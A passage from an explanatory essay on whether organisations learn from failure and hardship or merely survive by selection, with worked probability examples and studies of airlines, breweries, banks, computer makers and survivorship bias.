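Half of all learners get −1 on the first try and leave immediately. The rest start with 3, but some of them leave later. Four losses in a row, for example, bring the total down to −1. Let q be the chance that the total ever falls one point below where it started. Half the time this happens on the first try. The other half of the time the learner is 3 points up and has to fall by four points, one at a time, which has a probability of q⁴. So

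q = ½ + ½q⁴,

which gives q ≈ 0.54. About 54% of learners abandon the better option.

None of them misread a result or miscalculated. But those who left early believe the risky option pays −1, and they will never correct this belief, because choosing the safe option gives them no information about the risky one. Learners who were lucky at first also start with a false belief, that the risky option pays 3, but they keep choosing it and learn that it pays about 1. Averaged over all learners, the final estimate is about −0.05, although the true value is 1. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* makes the general point that such learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Denrell also shows that this bias arises even if learners only try an option less often after a bad result, rather than giving it up completely.

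A learner can avoid most of the damage by trying the risky option several times before judging it. After five tries, the average payoff is negative only 19% of the time, and after ten tries only 5%. The extra tries lose nothing on average here because the risky option is better. If it paid 1 or −3 instead, ten tries would lose 10 points on average. Whether an organisation should keep sampling therefore depends on how much it could gain from a better option and how much loss it can withstand while finding out.

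### Getting more from each failure

An airline can't keep a dangerous procedure in use just to better estimate the danger. But it can test the procedure in a flight simulator, record incidents that hurt nobody, and study what happened to other airlines. There are too many combinations of events to simulate them all, so real failures remain important.

In *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum distinguish four ways a railway can learn from accidents. It can analyse its own, copy what other railways did after theirs, adopt the recommendations of outside investigators, or follow new rules that regulators base on patterns across the industry. The last two don't depend on the railway's willingness to admit fault, and regulators can see a pattern even when each company has had only one such accident. But outside advice helps only if someone acts on it. British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's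 water deflector in 1995, and after the Air France crash in 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made them.

Varied failures probably help only if somebody can trace their causes. For every event in the airline data, a federal agency had described what went wrong, often in detail. The airline in Haunschild and Sullivan's interviews needed to know about both the ice and the missing covers before it could connect them. Without such an investigation, ten different accidents might look like unrelated bad luck.

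Blame makes this tracing harder. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many of their organisations' failures really deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but they said 70% to 90% were treated as if they did. Staff who expect blame have a good reason to keep quiet about a failure, and then nobody else can learn from it.

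## Whether hardship strengthens organisations or removes the weak ones

Breweries that survive a hard period may be strong because they learned from it or because the weak ones closed. A later study of the survivors leaves out the breweries that ran out of money. A hospital, however, usually stays open after a patient dies in surgery, so researchers can watch what it does next.

### Hidden frailty

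Suppose half of all new firms are sturdy, with a 2% chance of closing in a normal year, and half are frail, with a 20% chance. Nobody can tell from outside which are which. One group of 100 firms starts in a normal year. Another 100 start in a harsh year, which closes 10% of the sturdy firms and 60% of the frail ones. In the second year, both groups face the normal risks.

| | Mild first year | Harsh first year |
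|---|---|---|
| Firms that close in the first year | 11% | 35% |
| Sturdy firms left | 49 | 45 |
| Frail firms left | 40 | 20 |
| Survivors that close in the second year | 10.1% | 7.5% |
| Firms left after two years | 80 | 60 |

The survivors of the harsh year close less often in the second year because only 31% of them are frail, compared with 45% in the other group. No firm in either group has improved. Over the two years, twice as many firms closed in the group that had the harsh year, but someone who saw only the second-year rates might recommend a harsh start.

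The harsh year has this effect only because it closes a much larger share of frail firms than of sturdy ones. If it had closed 35% of each kind, half the survivors would still be frail, and 11% of all survivors would close in the second year, slightly more than in the mild group. The harsh group's advantage also shrinks as the mild group's frail firms close. By the tenth year, most of them have closed, and the closure rates are 3.5% for the harsh group and 4.5% for the mild one.

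Demographers use a general version of this model. Each firm's risk is a common risk h, which may change over time, multiplied by the firm's own fixed frailty. Frailty averages 1 across new firms and has a variance of v. If it follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative, the average risk among the survivors is

h / (1 + vH),

where H is the total of the common risk so far. If v is 1 and h is now 0.1 a year, survivors of a harsh start with H = 0.5 have an average risk of 6.7%, and survivors of a mild start with H = 0.1 have an average risk of 9.1%.

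But identical firms whose own risk falls with experience could follow exactly the same curve. All the firms in the table might be alike, with the harsh year closing 35% of them at random, and the rest might learn enough from it to lower their risk to 7.5%. The record of closures would be the same, but in this case the hardship would have made the survivors stronger.

### Breweries, newspapers and crowded markets

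Real organisations sometimes follow this pattern. Swaminathan (1996), in *Environmental conditions at founding and organizational mortality*, studied US breweries and Argentine newspapers, and judged conditions at founding by how many organisations were already in the industry and how intensely they competed. Organisations founded in adverse conditions closed more often at first, but beyond a certain age the survivors closed less often than organisations founded in easier conditions.

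Hidden frailty predicts this crossing, but Swaminathan derived the prediction from frailty together with learning at the level of the whole population of breweries or newspapers. The result is good evidence that the trial-by-fire pattern exists in these two industries, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan proposed in 1989 that a hard start does lasting harm. In their theory of density delay, organisations founded in a crowded industry remain more likely to close for as long as they exist. They start with too little money and time to build good routines, and other firms already serve the best customers. A newspaper that settles for a small, poor readership will hire and plan for that readership, and may find it hard to change later.

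Lasting harm and the removal of weak firms can happen together and mask each other's effects. If the harsh year in the table also raised every survivor's later risk by a third, the second-year death rate would be about 10%, almost the same as in the mild group. A researcher might conclude that founding conditions made no difference, even though the harsh conditions had removed many frail firms and damaged all the rest. The result also depends on the length of the study. If researchers estimate a single lifelong effect, the high early death rate may outweigh the lower rate among older survivors.

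Gaël Le Mens, Hannan and László Pólos (2011) brought founding conditions and learning into one model of how the risk of failure changes with age. A simple game shows why both are needed. Suppose a firm starts with k million dollars in reserve. Each year it gains a million with probability p or loses a million, and it closes when the reserve reaches zero. If p is above one half, the chance that the firm ever closes is

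((1 − p) / p)ᵏ.

A firm with a comfortable start has three million in reserve and a 0.6 chance of a good year. A firm with a hard start has two million, but it has learned to run well because of the shortage, so its chance of a good year is 0.7. Within three years, 9% of the firms with a hard start close, compared with 6.4% of the others. Of the firms still open, about 10% of those with a hard start will ever close, compared with about 25% of the others. This is the trial-by-fire pattern without hidden frailty, since every firm in a group began with the same reserve and odds.

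#### Ventures born in turbulent times

The benefit of a hard start may also depend on what comes afterwards. In *Born into chaos*, Motley, Eesley and Koo (2023) studied 1,060 ventures that Stanford alumni founded between 1960 and 2011. They measured turbulence by how far an industry's output deviated from a steady trend over the previous five years.

A turbulent start was associated with longer survival only when the industry later became even more turbulent and the founding team covered several roles, such as engineering, sales and finance. For a team with three roles, a one-standard-deviation increase in turbulence at founding was associated with 1.3 more years in operation. But the average team covered only about 1.5 roles, and for such a team the fitted model implies almost no effect.

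When the industry became calmer instead, the same increase in turbulence at founding was associated with a 28% lower chance that a team with three roles would sell the company or list it on a stock exchange. Two of the four predictions Motley and colleagues had made failed. Varied teams with turbulent starts were not clearly more likely to sell or list when turbulence grew, and they did not clearly close sooner when it fell.

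The proposed explanation is that varied teams in turbulent industries learn to debate decisions and keep their options open, and that the habit remains after conditions change. The survey didn't record how the teams made decisions, but these ventures took longer to raise money from investors, which fits the idea that they decided slowly. If this explanation is right, early turbulence prepares a venture for more turbulence but may hold it back in calm conditions.

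The study is a limited test of hardship because turbulence here means unpredictability, and an industry can be unpredictable because it is booming. The software industry's score peaked in 2003 because the five-year window included both the dot-com boom and the crash. Motley and colleagues also sorted ventures by comparing turbulence in the founding year with turbulence in the last year of operation, so a venture's group depended partly on when it closed, one of the outcomes they wanted to explain.

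### Red Queen competition

A firm is founded only once but faces rivals for as long as it is in business. Suppose a bank starts opening on Saturdays and takes customers from a neighbouring bank. The neighbour looks for an improvement of its own, finds one, and stops looking once its profits recover. The first bank then loses customers and looks for another improvement. After many such exchanges both banks are much better than they were, but neither has gained on the other.

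Researchers call this Red Queen competition, a name the biologist Leigh Van Valen took from *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. It resembles self-play between an attacker and a defender, except that a losing bank can go out of business. Selection alone could therefore produce the same escalation, because when the weakest banks close, the remaining ones face stronger rivals even if none of them has changed.

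In 1996, William Barnett and Morten Hansen looked for this process in the failure rates of Illinois banks. Banks with more recent experience of competition were less likely to fail, but those with more experience of competition in the distant past, or that had faced many different generations of rivals, were more likely to fail. They called the harmful effect of old experience a competency trap, in which an organisation remains good at something that no longer helps it. According to a strategy+business review of Barnett's later book on the subject, both Illinois banks and computer makers became stronger competitors after exposure to intense competition.

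The difference between recent and distant experience is useful but inconclusive evidence of learning. If each bank had a fixed quality and competition only removed the weak ones, its timing wouldn't matter. In the frailty example, a harsh year followed by four normal ones leaves the same mix of firms as four normal years followed by a harsh one, because each firm's chance of surviving all five years is the same in either order. Fixed frailty therefore can't explain why old competition predicts more failures and recent competition predicts fewer. Lessons that go out of date can explain it, but so could a market that changes until it no longer favours the kind of bank that competition once selected.

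#### Measuring a history of rivalry

Barnett and Pontikes (2008), in *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia*, applied the theory to 2,602 US makers of general-purpose computers. For each one they counted competitor-years. A company that faces ten rivals for ten years has 100 competitor-years of experience. In their model, a company's failure rate equals a baseline rate multiplied by

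exp( aK + b₁R + b₂D ).

K is the number of different rivals the company has faced. R is its recent experience and D its distant experience, both in competitor-years. A year of rivalry from δ years ago adds 1/√δ to R and the remainder to D, so last year's rivalry is entirely recent, rivalry from four years ago is half recent, and rivalry from nine years ago is one-third recent. The baseline accounts for other influences, such as the company's size, the state of the economy, and the number of rivals now and when the company entered the market.

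The theory predicts that a is positive, because adapting to each new rival makes failure more likely, and that b₁ is negative, because recent practice makes it less likely. If b₂ is positive, distant experience raises the failure rate. Suppose, for example, that a is 0.01 and each competitor-year, recent or distant, contributes −0.005. A company that has faced the same ten rivals for ten years would have a failure rate 33% below the baseline. A company that has faced 100 rivals for one year each has the same number of competitor-years, but its failure rate would be 65% above the baseline.

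Airlines, by contrast, seemed to learn more from accidents with varied causes. The difference may arise because adapting to a new rival can undo what a company did to cope with an old one, though neither study tested this explanation.

The effects of the model's terms are hard to separate because older companies tend to have high values on all of them. Among microcomputer makers, recent experience had a correlation of 0.89 with distant experience and 0.98 with the number of different rivals. The estimate for each term therefore depends on a few companies with unusual histories and could shift after a modest change to the model.

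Other work by Barnett gives more support to learning. In a study of Illinois banks that controlled for selection, banks with a single unit still benefited from having faced competition, but large banks with several units did not. The large banks benefited instead when they and their rivals held back from competing hard. Among hard disk drive makers, large companies led in technology, but past competition strengthened them less than it strengthened small ones. A company that can shield itself from its rivals has less reason to change and can survive without changing, so both learning and selection are weaker.

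#### Winning in the wrong market

A long run of success can also lead a company into a market it is poorly prepared for. Barnett and Pontikes followed makers of midrange computers, which were larger than personal computers and smaller than mainframes, as the microcomputer market grew. The number of US companies that made only microcomputers rose from two in 1975 to 535 in 1990.

They predicted that midrange makers with a long history of rivalry would be more likely to enter the new market and more likely to fail there. Competition had adapted these companies closely to midrange computers, so changing direction was especially risky for them. But managers who had seen their company win repeatedly took this as a sign that it could succeed at other things too. The estimates supported both predictions.

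Barnett and Pontikes controlled for current competition in both markets, because these companies might simply have been escaping a crowded one. They also controlled for size, since large companies can more easily afford to expand, but they used only three broad categories and put many of the 115 companies without size data in the smallest one by default. They inferred the managers' overconfidence from what the companies did and did not measure what the managers believed.

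Selection makes this mistake easier to commit. Every company that considers a new market has survived the old one, so its own history contains no fatal errors. It could learn from companies that tried a similar move and failed, but many of them no longer exist. In the computer data, 93% of the companies that left a market left the whole industry.

### Lessons drawn only from survivors

Managers also learn from other companies, but mostly see the ones that are still open. Strategic Management Society's *Why do so many businesses fail* cites US labour statistics showing that only 25% of new businesses last 15 years or more. A writer who interviews the founders of 15-year-old companies therefore misses about three quarters of the businesses that started at the same time.

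Denrell showed in 2003 that risky practices can look good when only the surviving companies are counted. Suppose 100 companies each put all their money into a single product, and half of them earn 20% while the other half lose 20%. Another 100 spread their money over many products, and half earn 5% while the other half lose 5%. Both groups break even on average. If every company that loses 20% closes, the remaining single-product companies earn an average of 20%, while the diversified companies still average zero.

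Someone who studies only the surviving companies will wrongly conclude that focus adds 20 percentage points a year, because the sample omits the 50 companies that chose the same strategy and closed. The data on the survivors are accurate, but interviewing more of them would only make the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Unlike the hot stove effect, which makes people give up good options after an early loss, this bias encourages them to take risks, because the losses are hidden and a bad or mediocre option looks excellent. Stories about hardship can mislead in the same way. The founders of a company that survived a recession may sincerely believe it taught them discipline, but some founders whose companies closed may have learned the same discipline.

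### Telling learning from selection

A register of every company that started, including those that closed, would correct the mistake about single-product companies. In the frailty example, it would show that 60 firms out of 100 survived the harsh start and 80 survived the mild one. But it wouldn't show whether the 60 had improved or had been sturdy all along. A company closes only once, so a record of closures has no earlier result for the same company to compare against.

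For that, researchers need to measure something that can change while the organisation stays open, such as its error rate, and measure it more than once. The change in the average then splits into two parts:

change in average = (survivors now − survivors before) + (survivors before − everyone before).

Suppose ten restaurants average 60 points in a hygiene inspection. After a recession, six are left, and they average 68. If these six had averaged 66 before the recession, two points of the eight-point rise came from changes within the restaurants and six from the closure of the others. Haunschild and Sullivan likewise compared each airline with its own past.

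Even the two points may not be due to the recession. Restaurants that were already improving may have been more likely to survive it, so researchers need several earlier inspections to see the trend. Luck can also hide improvement. If an unusually good inspection just before the recession helped some restaurants keep their customers, their next score will probably fall even if they have learned something.

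Companies that go through hardship may also differ from others before it has any effect, because founders choose when to start. A recession may deter founders with weak plans, so that the companies started during it are better from the first day, or it may push people who have lost their jobs into business with little preparation. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying events that strike regardless of quality, such as a flood that reaches only one side of a street, or by assigning the exposure at random.

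Even random exposure doesn't give a fair comparison if researchers then look only at the survivors. The two groups in the frailty example started with exactly the same mix of firms, as random assignment would produce on average, but their survivors still differed. Suppose any firm that survives a harsh year would also have survived a mild one. The 65 survivors of the harsh year then correspond to 65 of the 89 survivors of the mild year, but nobody knows which 65. About nine of the 89 close in the second year. If all nine are among the matching 65, the closure rate for those 65 is about 14%, compared with 7.5% for the survivors of the harsh year, and the harsh year seems to have helped. If none of them are, the rate is 0%, and the harsh year seems to have done harm. We therefore can't tell from the closures whether the harsh year helped or harmed the firms that survived it.

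A hardship that doesn't force any organisation to close would give a much clearer answer. A health service could pick half of its hospitals at random for surprise emergency drills, then count serious errors at all its hospitals over the next few years. Every hospital would still be there to measure. If the hospitals with drills made fewer errors, by more than chance could explain, the drills must have changed something inside them. Counting errors separately for emergencies that the drills had never covered would show how far the improvement extended beyond what was practised.
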